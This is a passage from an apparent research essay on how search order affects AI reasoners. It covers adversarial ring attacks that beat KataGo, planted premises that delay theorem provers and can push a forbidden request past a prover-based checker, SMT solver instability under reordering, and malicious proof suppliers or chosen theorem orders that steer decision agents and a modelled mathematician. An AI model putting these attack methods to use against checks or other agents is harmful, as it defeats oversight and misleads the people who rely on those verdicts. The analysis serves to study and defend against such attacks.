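Search order seems to affect whether KataGo corrects its misjudgement in time. In Pelrine's experience, ring attacks work better the less KataGo searches near the ring. In one of his wins against the December 2023 network, the final threat to the ring was also a natural move for another purpose. He suspects this made KataGo less likely to examine the threat. KataGo also misplayed that position with 4,096 visits. If Pelrine is right, he used the search order deliberately, but the trap still depended on the network misjudging the ring.

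Another attack by Tseng and colleagues shows how much the length of the refutation matters. Their "gift" attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, which later lets a dead group come back to life. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its success fell sharply above 1,024 visits. The network misjudges these positions too, but the punishment follows after a small, fixed number of moves, whereas in a ring attack the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

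Misjudgement better explains why KataGo falls into the trap, though search order helps explain why it stays there. The acceptance test described in the opening section fails first, because the network rates a losing move as good. The same wrong values then steer visits away from the line that would expose the error. An order-swap test could measure how much this second effect adds by forcing early visits to the refuting line without increasing the total number of visits. The experiments so far have varied that total instead.

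### How much more search helps

Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, found the last position in each where it could still have won, and searched again with more visits:

| Visits | Positions where KataGo ranked a winning move first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

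Extra visits rescued most of these positions, so search can correct the network's error. But the games came from an earlier attacker, which had trained against at most 256 visits. The final attacker set deeper traps. In samples of 25 games from each attacker, the average distance from the decisive mistake to the capture rose from 6.4 moves to 8.4. Searching every legal move to that depth is impractical, because with about 200 legal moves per turn, looking eight moves ahead means examining more than 10¹⁸ positions.

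The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits on each, a thousand times as many. It still chose a losing move in all five. These were hard cases, because KataGo had already failed them once.

Increasing KataGo's search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million visits, raised its win rate over whole games from about 3% to 28%. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

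A modest increase in search is enough to stop some attackers. One that Tseng and colleagues trained against the nine-round program won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The attacker in the table above also never trained against more than 512 visits, yet it won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536. A defender therefore can't assume that searching far more than the attacker's training opponents did will be enough.

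## What search order can and cannot change in theorem provers

A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof that a statement, the goal, follows from a list of premises. It accepts the goal only when it has a complete proof, whereas KataGo's acceptance test was a neural network's estimate, which could be wrong. The prover's heuristics affect where it searches but don't change what counts as a proof.

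### The given-clause loop

Leading provers such as E and Vampire add the negation of the goal to the premises and look for a contradiction. If they find one, the goal follows from the premises.

These provers first rewrite everything as clauses, which are statements of the form "A or B or C". For example, "if p then q" becomes "not p, or q". Two clauses can combine into a new one, as when "p" and "not p, or q" give "q". Combining "q" with "not q" leaves an empty clause, which stands for a contradiction.

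The prover sorts its clauses into a processed and an unprocessed set, and at the start every clause is unprocessed. It then repeats a loop, which *ProofWatch* (2018) describes:

1. Pick one unprocessed clause, called the given clause.
2. Combine it with the processed clauses in every way the rules allow.
3. Move it to the processed set, and add the new clauses to the unprocessed set.

The loop ends when the prover finds a contradiction, runs out of unprocessed clauses or reaches a resource limit, according to *ENIGMAWatch* (2019).

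Step 1 sets the search order. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) names age and weight as the two most common criteria. The prover alternates in a fixed ratio between preferring older clauses and preferring lighter ones, meaning those with fewer symbols. The Vampire experiments in *Selecting the Selection* (2016) used a ratio of one pick by age to five by weight. These heuristics are still rough, and *ProofWatch* notes that most of the clauses they select are useless for the proof.

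A selection rule is fair if it delays no clause forever. Picking the oldest clause is fair because only finitely many clauses are older than any given one. Picking the lightest is also fair if the problem has finitely many symbols, because only finitely many distinct clauses can then be lighter than a given one. But that number may be enormous, and an attacker can exploit this.

### Delaying a clause the proof needs

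Suppose a prover has to show that an object a has property g. It starts with five clauses, and a clause's weight is the number of letters in it, leaving out "not" and "or":

| Clause | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| r(a) | a has property r | 2 |
| s(a) | a has property s | 2 |
| t(a) | a has property t | 2 |
| not r(x), or not s(x), or not t(x), or g(x) | anything with r, s and t also has g | 8 |
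| not g(a) | the goal, assumed false | 2 |

A prover that always picks the lightest clause takes the four short ones first and the long rule fifth. It then removes the rule's conditions one at a time and reaches the contradiction on the eighth pick.

Now an attacker plants three premises about an unrelated property n:

- n(a), with weight 2
- if n(x) then n(f(x)), with weight 5
- if n(x) then n(h(x)), with weight 5

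These are harmless as statements, but they generate endless facts: n(f(a)), n(h(a)), n(f(f(a))) and so on. The number of such facts doubles with each extra symbol. Before the prover picks the long rule, it has to work through the 63 facts that are lighter, plus the two planted rules. The needed rule moves from the fifth pick to the 70th. If it had 20 symbols instead of 8, then 262,143 planted facts would come before it. (This assumes that the prover applies the planted rules only to facts. If it also combines them with each other, the delay is longer.)

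Selecting some clauses by age limits the damage. Suppose the planted premises are at the top of the file, and the prover repeats a cycle of one pick by age and five by weight. It reaches the needed rule by the 13th pick, however heavy the rule is. But the clauses it derives from that rule still compete with the planted facts for selection.

Premises can have this effect without anyone intending it. Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues, in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, write that irrelevant premises often enlarge the search so much that finding a proof becomes impossible. *Selecting the Selection* cites the observation that a strategy usually solves a problem very fast if at all, which suggests that after a long delay the strategy will often find no proof. Fairness also fails if the prover throws clauses away. *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving*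 (2018) mentions that provers may discard exceptionally heavy clauses to keep the list manageable, and the proof could need one of them.

### What "no proof found" means

A prover is sound if every goal it proves really follows from the premises. Soundness depends on the individual steps of a proof, so it holds in any search order. If the premises are true, no order can make a sound prover prove something false. Order can change only how long the search takes, which proof the prover finds, and whether it finds one before giving up. (Which proof comes first may matter a lot to an agent that chooses its actions by proof.)

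A planted premise can be false and still be consistent with the others. The prover may then derive false conclusions, but it could derive them under any search order, so their cause is the false premise.

Delaying a proof can still mislead a user who reads "no proof found" as "false". A timeout is no evidence that the goal is false. If the prover runs out of clauses to process, without having discarded any it needed, the goal doesn't follow from the premises, but it may not be false. For example, neither "p" nor "not p" follows from "p or q" alone. To learn whether a goal is false, the user has to ask for a proof of its negation.

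The harm from the delay depends on what the system does by default. If it allows every request unless a prover finds a violation, an attacker who delays the proof gets a forbidden request through. If it blocks every request until a prover shows that the request is safe, the same attack only makes the system less useful.

A timeout reveals little about whether a set of formulas is consistent. People believed that a 2010 version of SUMO, a collection of 55,588 formal statements about everyday concepts, was consistent until a competition between provers exposed a contradiction. Schulz and colleagues later looked for more contradictions by running the prover E on 48,600 subsets of SUMO for up to three seconds each. E found a contradiction in 653 subsets and timed out on 41,381, about 85%. A user who had tried only a few subsets would probably have seen no contradiction and might have concluded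 that there was none. All 653 contradictions involved the same faulty definition of the union of two sets.

### When the premises contradict each other

Soundness gives no protection once the premises contradict each other, because every goal then follows from them. Suppose the premises are "p" and "if p then q", and an attacker plants "not q". The prover combines the first two to get "q", then combines that with "not q" to get the empty clause. This derivation doesn't use the goal, so it proves any goal, including an unrelated statement r.

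| Goal | Before "not q" is planted | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| q | proof in two steps | proof in two steps |
| not q | search ends without a proof | proof in one step |
| r | search ends without a proof | proof in two steps |

Search order can now change what a reasoner concludes. Suppose it tries to prove "q" and "not q" side by side, one step at a time, and adopts whichever it proves first. Before the attack it would have adopted "q", but now it adopts "not q" because that proof is one step shorter. If it had continued for one more step, it would have proved both and discovered that its premises were inconsistent.

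Another check is whether a proof uses the assumption that the goal is false. If a proof of r never uses "not r", the premises are contradictory. But the one-step proof of "not q" passes this check because it combines the planted premise with the assumption "q".

Provers have used contradictions that nobody planted as an attack. *Graph2Tac* (2024) reports that one package of test theorems contained an axiom stating "False", which was meant for use during development. One learned prover found this axiom and used it to prove 192 of the package's 500 test theorems.

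The acceptance test can also have gaps. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a language model that writes computer-checkable proofs in the language Lean. *LeanTree* (2025) points out that two of the model's published proofs of competition problems are incorrect. Both contain a library-search command that leaves part of the proof unfinished, much like writing "proof omitted". One safeguard is to have a separate program check every proof. The solver in *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) supplies a checkable proof whenever it reports a contradiction.

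### Solvers that fail when their input is reordered

Sundance is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas about numbers, arrays and other data can all be true together. Engineers use such solvers to verify software. A tool gives the solver a description of the program and the claim that the program breaks a certain rule. If the solver finds a contradiction, the program never breaks the rule. The solver may also run out of time or return "unknown".

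In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured how often irrelevant changes make these proofs fail. They took 17,043 queries, each of which should end in a contradiction, from six verification projects. They changed each query by reordering its statements, renaming its symbols or changing the solver's random seed, and ran 60 variants for each kind of change through the solver Z3 with a limit of 60 seconds. Roughly speaking, a query was unstable if between 5% and 95% of its variants succeeded.

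With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of queries were unstable, and in one project the share reached 5.0%. In that project, 36.9% of the unstable queries were detected only by reordering, compared with 6.8% for renaming and 3.9% for reseeding. Raising the time limit to 150 seconds barely changed the share of unstable queries.

Order inside the solver matters too. Zhou and colleagues found 285 queries that became unstable between two versions of Z3, and traced 192 of them to two small code changes that affected how Z3 orders the parts of an "or" statement.

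These failures are consistent with soundness. *Instability Track for SMT-COMP*, by Shah, Zhou and colleagues, sorts them into quick "unknown" answers and timeouts. In both cases the user loses a proof but doesn't get a false one.

An example from Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, shows how order can decide whether the solver succeeds. The solver has these premises:

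- f(0) > 0 and f(3) < 0
- Rule A: f(x+1) > f(x) for every x
- Rule B: f(f(x)) > f(x+2) > f(x) for every x

Applying rule A at 0, 1 and 2 gives f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0, which contradicts f(3) < 0. But the solver could go on applying the rules forever, so it gives every term a depth and stops at a depth limit, which is 3 here. Terms in the input have depth 0. Rule A adds 1 to the depth, and rule B, which creates more new terms, adds 3.

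The solver can reach f(2) at depth 2 by using rule A twice, or at depth 3 by using rule B once. If it explores the depth-2 route first, it can apply rule A again and complete the proof. Otherwise, that step would exceed the depth limit, so the solver returns "unknown".

Cebeci and colleagues changed Z3 so that it records the lowest depth it has found for a term. They tested this on 5,500 variants of 55 queries, most of which were known to be troublesome. "Unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29, and the number of queries whose variants produced both "unknown" answers and proofs fell from 27 to 4. Timeouts hardly changed, falling from 1,813 to 1,779.

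Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, isolated the effect of order by shuffling only the statements and keeping variable names fixed. They tested the solvers Z3 and cvc5 on three kinds of problem. Between 0% and 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the kind of problem. Among queries that had already timed out on at least one of the solvers, 1% to 29% were unstable. Their definition of "unstable" differs from Mariposa's, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

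Researchers disagree about how much of this instability is avoidable. In an earlier study, *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci and colleagues examined 11 unstable queries and found a fixable cause for each: solver bugs in six, poor settings in two and mistaken expectations about the solver in three. But they did not choose the queries systematically. The *Instability Track* proposal, however, says that instability is still prevalent after the fixes available in 2025.

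The closest evidence on planted premises is in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, where Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78% of the instability in existing query sets to irrelevant context. The effect may be smaller in some tools. In *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025), giving the verification tool Verus more background facts increased instability only slightly in most of the four projects tested.

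The changes in these experiments were not designed to make proofs fail, so the shares probably understate what an attacker could do. If 4% of a query's possible orders fail, Mariposa's definition counts the query as stable, but an attacker who can run the same solver and tries 60 random orders has a 91% chance of finding one that fails. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2025) proposes putting every query into a standard form before solving, which would remove much of the attacker's choice.

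### Language-model provers and deliberate attacks

Language models that write Lean proofs are also sensitive to wording. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, rewrote each of 488 problems in 5 to 15 equivalent ways, for example by reordering arguments or rearranging the algebra. In one half of the set, the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 78.4% of the original problems with eight attempts per problem, and 71.1% when given a random rewrite instead. In the other half, its score fell from 61.7% to 59.7%. The rewrites combine reordering with other changes, so these figures don't isolate the effect of order.

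Varying a problem's wording can also help the prover. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 66.8% of the second half when all 64 attempts per problem used the original wording, and 68.8% when Olejniczak and colleagues divided the attempts among eight rewrites. For several problems, the model failed all 64 attempts at the original but succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts at a rewrite, or even in all 16.

Attackers could also target provers that draw on a large library, because these provers first select the premises that look useful. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) found that better retrieval of premises leads to more successful proofs. An attacker who could add lemmas to the library might therefore try to crowd out the ones a proof needs. As long as the added lemmas are true and Lean checks the result, the worst outcome would again be that the prover fails to find a proof.

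No deliberate attack on clause selection, learned premise selection or language-model provers in Lean appears to have been published. The closest is in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which attacks a neural network that predicts whether a logical formula can be true. In one example, changing a few clauses reduced the network's confidence in the correct answer from 100% to 0.59%. This network doesn't produce a proof that a checker could reject.

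## Agents that act on the first proof they find

Search order can't make a sound prover derive something false from true premises. But if an agent uses proofs to decide what to do, the proof it finds first can change its action, and sometimes that action makes the proved statement true.

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill and cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe agents that make this choice by searching for proofs. Such an agent can read its own source code and that of its "universe", a very short program that gives a payoff of 5 if the agent takes 5 and 10 if it takes 10.

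Suppose the agent looks for proofs of statements of this form:

if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y

The agent looks for a proof that if it takes 5, it gets x, and if it takes 10, it gets y. It acts on the first such proof it finds, taking 5 if x is greater than y and 10 otherwise. The statement with x = 5 and y = 10 follows directly from the universe's program. But there can also be a valid proof with x = 5 and y = 0, and an agent that finds this proof first takes the 5.

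### How the misleading statement comes true

In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If the agent takes 5, then "if I take 10, I get 0" and "if I take 10, I get a million" are both true, because the agent doesn't take 10. Logicians call such statements vacuously true.

To prove the misleading statement before it acts, the agent needs Löb's theorem, from 1955. The theorem applies to formal systems that can express facts about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If □P means "P is provable", the theorem is

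□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. The system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it can already prove, even though the conditional merely expresses trust in the system's own proofs.

Now let M be the misleading statement, "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". The argument goes as follows:

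1. Suppose M is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of M before a proof of any rival statement.
3. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes 5.
4. The universe pays 5, so the first half of M is true.
5. The agent doesn't take 10, so the second half of M is vacuously true.
6. Therefore, if M is provable, M is true.
7. The agent's formal system can carry out steps 1 to 6 itself, so it proves "if M is provable, then M is true".
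8. By Löb's theorem, the system proves M.

The agent then finds this proof and takes 5.

Search order matters at step 2. If the agent would reach the honest proof first, it takes 10, M is false, and a sound system has no proof of M. The system must also be able to prove step 2, which requires detailed knowledge of the agent's search order. Benson-Tilsen (2014) points out in *UDT with known search order* that step 2 can't always hold, because otherwise the same argument would also prove that the agent takes 10, which is a contradiction.

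Demski and Garrabrant's first version of the agent doesn't need step 2, because only a proof in favour of 5 can end its search early. If it finds one, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10 by default. With enough time, this agent always takes 5.

A proof checker would not catch the error, because the proof is valid and its conclusion is true. The agent's mistake is to treat "if I take 10, I get 0" as a forecast of what would happen if it took the 10, when the statement is true only because the agent won't take the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious and note that the agent can't escape the error by thinking longer.

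Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but real agents have limited time and memory. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for systems with limited resources, so these limits don't by themselves rule out the argument.

### Predicting the choice from the search order

Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly how the search order determines the choice, for one simple kind of agent. "UDT" is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should choose the policy with the best expected result, given that its algorithm follows that policy. Benson-Tilsen studied a logical version by Vladimir Slepnev, with these assumptions:

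- The universe is a fixed, known program, and the payoff depends only on the agent's action.
- The formal system can prove the true payoff of each action.
- The agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given statement is provable.
- For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order. It records the first one for which "if I take this action, I get this payoff" is provable.
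- The agent takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. A fixed rule settles ties.

With the oracle, the agent can find out about any provable statement, so only the order in which it asks about payoffs matters.

Benson-Tilsen first proves that the agent records either an action's true payoff or the first payoff it asked about. If the agent records a false payoff, the system has proved two different payoffs for the same action, so it can also prove that the agent doesn't take that action. Every payoff is then vacuously provable for that action, so the agent must have recorded the first one it asked about.

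The agent's choice therefore depends on just two numbers per action: the true payoff and the first payoff it asks about. When there are two actions, the agent takes the worse one if both of that action's numbers are higher than the first payoff it asks about for the better action. In the five-and-ten problem, with 0, 5 and 10 as the possible payoffs and ties going to the 10-dollar bill, this gives:

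| First payoff asked about for taking 5 | First payoff asked about for taking 10 | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5 or 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0, 5 or 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 or 10 | 0 | 5 |

The misleading proof works only in the last row. Suppose the system can prove that the agent doesn't take 10. The system can then prove any payoff for taking 10, and the agent records 0 because it asks about 0 first. It records at least 5 for taking 5, so it takes 5. So if "the agent doesn't take 10" is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem then makes it provable. If the agent had asked about 10 first, it would have recorded 10 and taken it, and the argument would have failed.

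Comparing these rows is similar to an order-swap test because the universe and its payoffs stay the same. But the search order is part of the agent's program, so changing it also changes which statements about the agent are provable.

Benson-Tilsen proves that when there are more than two actions, exactly one wins all of its pairwise comparisons, and the agent takes that one. Anyone who knows the two numbers for each action can find that action in a single pass through the list.

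### The chicken rule

In the table, asking about 0 first for both actions gives the right answer only because the program breaks ties in favor of the 10-dollar bill. If the two bills swapped places in the program, asking in the same order would make the agent take the 5.

Benson-Tilsen shows that only one strategy guarantees the best available payoff when the designer doesn't know the true payoffs in advance. For every action, the agent must first ask about the highest possible payoff, or about a made-up payoff above all the others if there is no highest. With any other order, the agent starts with too low a payoff for some action, and can instead choose another action whose true payoff is far worse.

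This strategy has the same effect as the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", which Vladimir Nesov had already suggested and which appears in Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). Under this rule, the agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it immediately takes that action.

The chicken rule keeps a sound system from proving the misleading statement "if I take 10, I get 0". The system can already prove the true statement "if I take 10, I get 10". If it could prove both, it could combine them to prove that the agent doesn't take the 10. The rule would then make the agent take the 10, so the system would have proved something false, which a sound system can't do. The agent therefore finds only the true payoffs, compares 5 with 10, and takes the 10.

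Slepnev's earlier approach searched for proofs up to a fixed length, but nothing about the universe indicates what that length should be. According to the post, an agent without a limit may find a "silly" proof and stop before it reaches the serious one. The chicken rule removes the silly proofs, so the agent can safely stop at the first payoff it proves for each action.

The rule makes the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, as Benson-Tilsen puts it, and it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The model also relies on an oracle that no real computer could have. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent takes any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this might only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

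### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule can also create a new misleading argument. In Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent gets 10 points for crossing a bridge safely, 0 for not crossing and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge during the crossing. The troll blows it up only if the agent crosses for a bad reason.

In one version, the agent reasons with probabilities and has a chicken rule that makes it cross if it is certain that it won't. The troll treats this rule as a bad reason to cross. The agent can then reason as follows. Suppose it can prove that crossing gives −10 but crosses anyway. Staying is worth 0, so it can't have crossed for the payoff. The chicken rule must have made it cross, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. This shows that if "crossing gives −10" is provable, then it is true, so by Löb's theorem it is provable.

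The agent therefore never crosses, although the bridge would be safe if it crossed for an ordinary reason. It would refuse even if the explosion carried a penalty of only 0.000001, because it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion and never weighs the risk against the gain. An agent that learns from experience and occasionally explores at random might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then stop once it found the proof.

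In the purely logical version, the agent considers every payoff it can prove and takes the best, yet it still doesn't cross the bridge, so search order isn't the cause. Demski finds that decision more understandable, since the agent can't prove that its own logic is consistent, but objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode.

Demski calls the result a catch-22 because agents need the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule exposes them to this argument. One commenter defended the agent by arguing that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That would mean proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. A reply compared this to judging a chess move. A player should work out what follows from the move without assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise, they might reject a good move just because they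 don't expect to play it.

### Other ways to block spurious proofs

The agent in *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) collects every provable pair of action and outcome and acts on the best pair. In the five-and-ten problem, "if I take 10, I get 10" is always among these pairs, so a misleading proof that taking 10 yields 0 can't displace it. This has the same effect as asking about the highest payoff first for every action, the order that Benson-Tilsen found to be safe. Comparing all the proofs doesn't solve Troll Bridge, however, because the logical version of that problem uses an agent of this kind.

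An agent that searches short proofs first takes the 10 in the five-and-ten problem, because the legitimate proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too, and that they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested a related test, which would reject "if P, then Q" when the shortest way to prove it is to disprove P or to prove Q. The reply was that someone could defeat the test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

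Hiding the agent's code from the prover blocks step 7 of the misleading argument, which the prover can't carry out without that code among its axioms. One comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* observes that this restores a clean separation between the agent's decision and the rest of the world. But it is a serious drawback for the agents Benson-Tilsen had in mind, which are supposed to recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction.

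Uncertainty alone often doesn't help, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake within that 95%. Demski and Garrabrant consider having the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that it learns what really happens. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes this as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that assign probabilities to logical statements. Random exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore, and even then it may learn the wrong lesson. For example, a security guard who steals once, unpredictably, may escape punishment, but nobody would hire a guard who steals as a matter of policy.

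None of these proposals gives a general account of what would happen if an agent did something it provably won't do. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a decision theory for generally intelligent agents needs such an account.

Some later work avoids proof-based agents. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study how agents can keep their properties as they change over time. They write that Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, and they work with agents that maximise expected utility instead.

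### What an attacker could do

The five-and-ten problem can arise without an attacker. The designer chooses a search order, and the agent misleads itself by reasoning about that order. Demski and Garrabrant present the problem as a sign that we don't understand how agents should reason about their own actions, not as a failure they expect in future machines.

An outsider could produce the same failure deliberately by supplying the proof. Writing as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev describes an agent that gets proofs from a separate search program and checks them before acting. Action 1 pays 5 and anything else pays 10. The malicious search program looks only for a proof of this statement:

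if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it takes any other action, it gets at most 5

If a proof exists, the program finds it and passes it to the agent. The agent checks it and takes action 1, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

The attacker can manipulate the agent using only valid proofs. Nesov commented that the malicious program differs from a normal one only in ignoring the natural proofs. He added that if an agent takes such a program seriously, "it can argue you into doing anything at all". An agent that accepts proofs from outside therefore needs to know how the sender selected them, as well as whether they are valid.

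An attacker who could reorder the questions in Benson-Tilsen's model would have almost as much control. They would put the highest possible payoff first for the action they want and the lowest first for every other action. By Benson-Tilsen's theorem, the agent would then take the attacker's action if that action's true payoff is above the lowest possible. The chicken rule would prevent this.

Another kind of attacker can predict what the agent will do and tell it the prediction. If the agent would fulfil whichever of two predictions it heard, the attacker can choose its action by choosing which one to announce. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent can partly defend itself by deciding in advance how to respond to whatever it hears. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, considers more broadly how adversaries could exploit weaknesses in an agent's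 decision theory or implant new ones.

An attacker might also change the agent's surroundings instead of the agent. Suppose the agent searches short proofs first, and someone adds a long, pointless computation to the part of the universe that yields 10. The proof that the agent can get 10 has to follow this computation, so it becomes longer. The misleading proof can skip the computation because it relies on the agent never taking the action that yields 10, so it may now come first. Slepnev warns that this could also happen by accident.

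It is less clear whether an attacker could guarantee the result this way. The commenter orthonormal asked whether someone could design a universe in which the agent always finds a chosen spurious proof first, and Slepnev didn't know. Another commenter, gRR, proposed several such universes. Slepnev found gaps in the early arguments and questioned a step in the last one, and the discussion didn't settle the question.

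## Changing a mathematician's beliefs with true theorems in a chosen order

The agents in the previous section acted on statements they could prove and had no opinion about the rest. Mathematicians have opinions about statements that nobody has proved or refuted, and they revise those opinions as they learn new theorems. In a natural model of this process, someone who chooses which theorems a mathematician sees first can make almost any unproved statement look likely or unlikely, using only theorems with correct proofs.

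### Uncertainty about what follows

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts you already know. Someone who knows the definition of π but not its billionth digit is uncertain in this way, whereas someone who has tossed a coin but not looked at it is missing a fact about the world. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, points out that ordinary probability theory can't represent logical uncertainty, because it requires anyone who is certain of some premises to be certain of everything that follows from them.

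No computer can meet that requirement. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no computable probability function gives probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the axioms for whole numbers from the previous section), so any computable reasoner must be unsure of some theorems.

Mathematicians constantly rely on such uncertain opinions. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) explains that anyone building a proof must repeatedly decide which claim to try to establish next, guided by a sense of what is probably true. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) describes a mathematician as maintaining a web of confidences in different statements, and cites the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that these confidences might be updated in a broadly Bayesian way.

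A simple version of this model treats the mathematician as a program, P, that gives every sentence of arithmetic a probability. It makes three assumptions:

- P is computable, so the program always finishes and returns a number.
- P respects the logic of "and", "or" and "not". For example, P(s) and P(not s) add up to 1.
- P gives no theorem a probability of zero.

When the mathematician sees a proof of a theorem, it updates by Bayes' rule, discarding every possibility in which the theorem is false and scaling up the probability of the rest. Here a theorem is any sentence that Peano arithmetic proves, a refutable sentence is one whose negation it proves, and some sentences are neither.

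### A theorem that halves the odds

Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, written by May 2016, shows how to manipulate this mathematician. The "troll" is whoever chooses the theorems. The simplest version of the proof, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, starts with an undecided sentence x whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The troll looks for a theorem b that the mathematician would consider no more than 50% likely if x were true:

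P(b given x) ≤ 1/2

Since b is a theorem, "if x then b" is one too, because a conditional is true whenever its second half is true. The troll shows the mathematician this conditional.

Suppose the mathematician starts with P(x) = 0.80, and P(b given x) is exactly 1/2. The conditional rules out one possibility:

| Possibility | Before | After learning "if x then b" |
|---|---|---|
| x is true and b is true | 0.40 | 0.40 |
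| x is true and b is false | 0.40 | ruled out |
| x is false | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The odds of x were 0.80 to 0.20, or 4 to 1. Now they are 0.40 to 0.20, or 2 to 1. Everything in the "x is false" row survives, because the conditional is vacuously true there. So in general

new odds of x = old odds of x × P(b given x)

and the odds fall by at least half.

The axiom of choice, a basic principle of set theory, provides a real example of the same effect. It implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that a solid ball can be split into a few pieces that fit together into two balls of the original size. Demski notes that learning this may reduce someone's belief in the axiom.

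### Why the troll can always find one

Suppose there were no suitable b, so that every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given x. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2 given x. A program could then take any sentence s, compute P(s given x), and output "yes" if it is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. The program would always finish, and would output "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence.

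No program can answer every sentence of arithmetic with yes or no, saying yes whenever Peano arithmetic proves the sentence and no whenever it refutes it. Suppose a program D could. Sentences of arithmetic can refer to themselves indirectly, so there is a sentence s that amounts to "D answers no to s". If D answers no, s is true, and Peano arithmetic can prove it by tracing D's run step by step, so D should have answered yes. If D answers yes, a similar trace refutes s, so D should have answered no.

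An ordinary search for proofs doesn't get round this. It eventually recognises every theorem and every refutable sentence, but on a sentence that is neither, it runs forever. The mathematician in the model has to give those sentences a number too, and this is what makes it vulnerable. (If P can only approximate its probabilities, the troll may have to settle for a b very slightly above 1/2, which makes no practical difference.)

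### Five theorems, and the way back up

After the update, the mathematician is still a computable probability assignment that respects "and", "or" and "not" and rules out no theorem. So the same argument applies again, with a new b. If each theorem exactly halves the odds, the mathematician's belief changes like this:

| Theorems shown | Odds of x | Probability of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
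| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1 to 8 | 0.11 |

Five true theorems have taken the mathematician from fairly confident to very doubtful, and x may still be true.

To raise the probability of x, the troll applies the same trick to "not x". There is also a theorem b with P(b given not x) ≤ 1/2, and learning "if not x then b" at least halves the odds of "not x", so it at least doubles the odds of x. (Demski writes this theorem in the equivalent form "if c then x", where c is refutable.) If the odds of x start at 1 to 8, ten doublings would bring them to 128 to 1, a probability of 0.992. The troll can repeat both tricks as long as the probability of x stays strictly between 0 and 1.

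### Whether order does the harm

Under Bayes' rule, the order in which the mathematician sees a given finite set of theorems doesn't affect their final beliefs, because each update only discards possibilities. An order-swap test that compared only final beliefs would find no difference.

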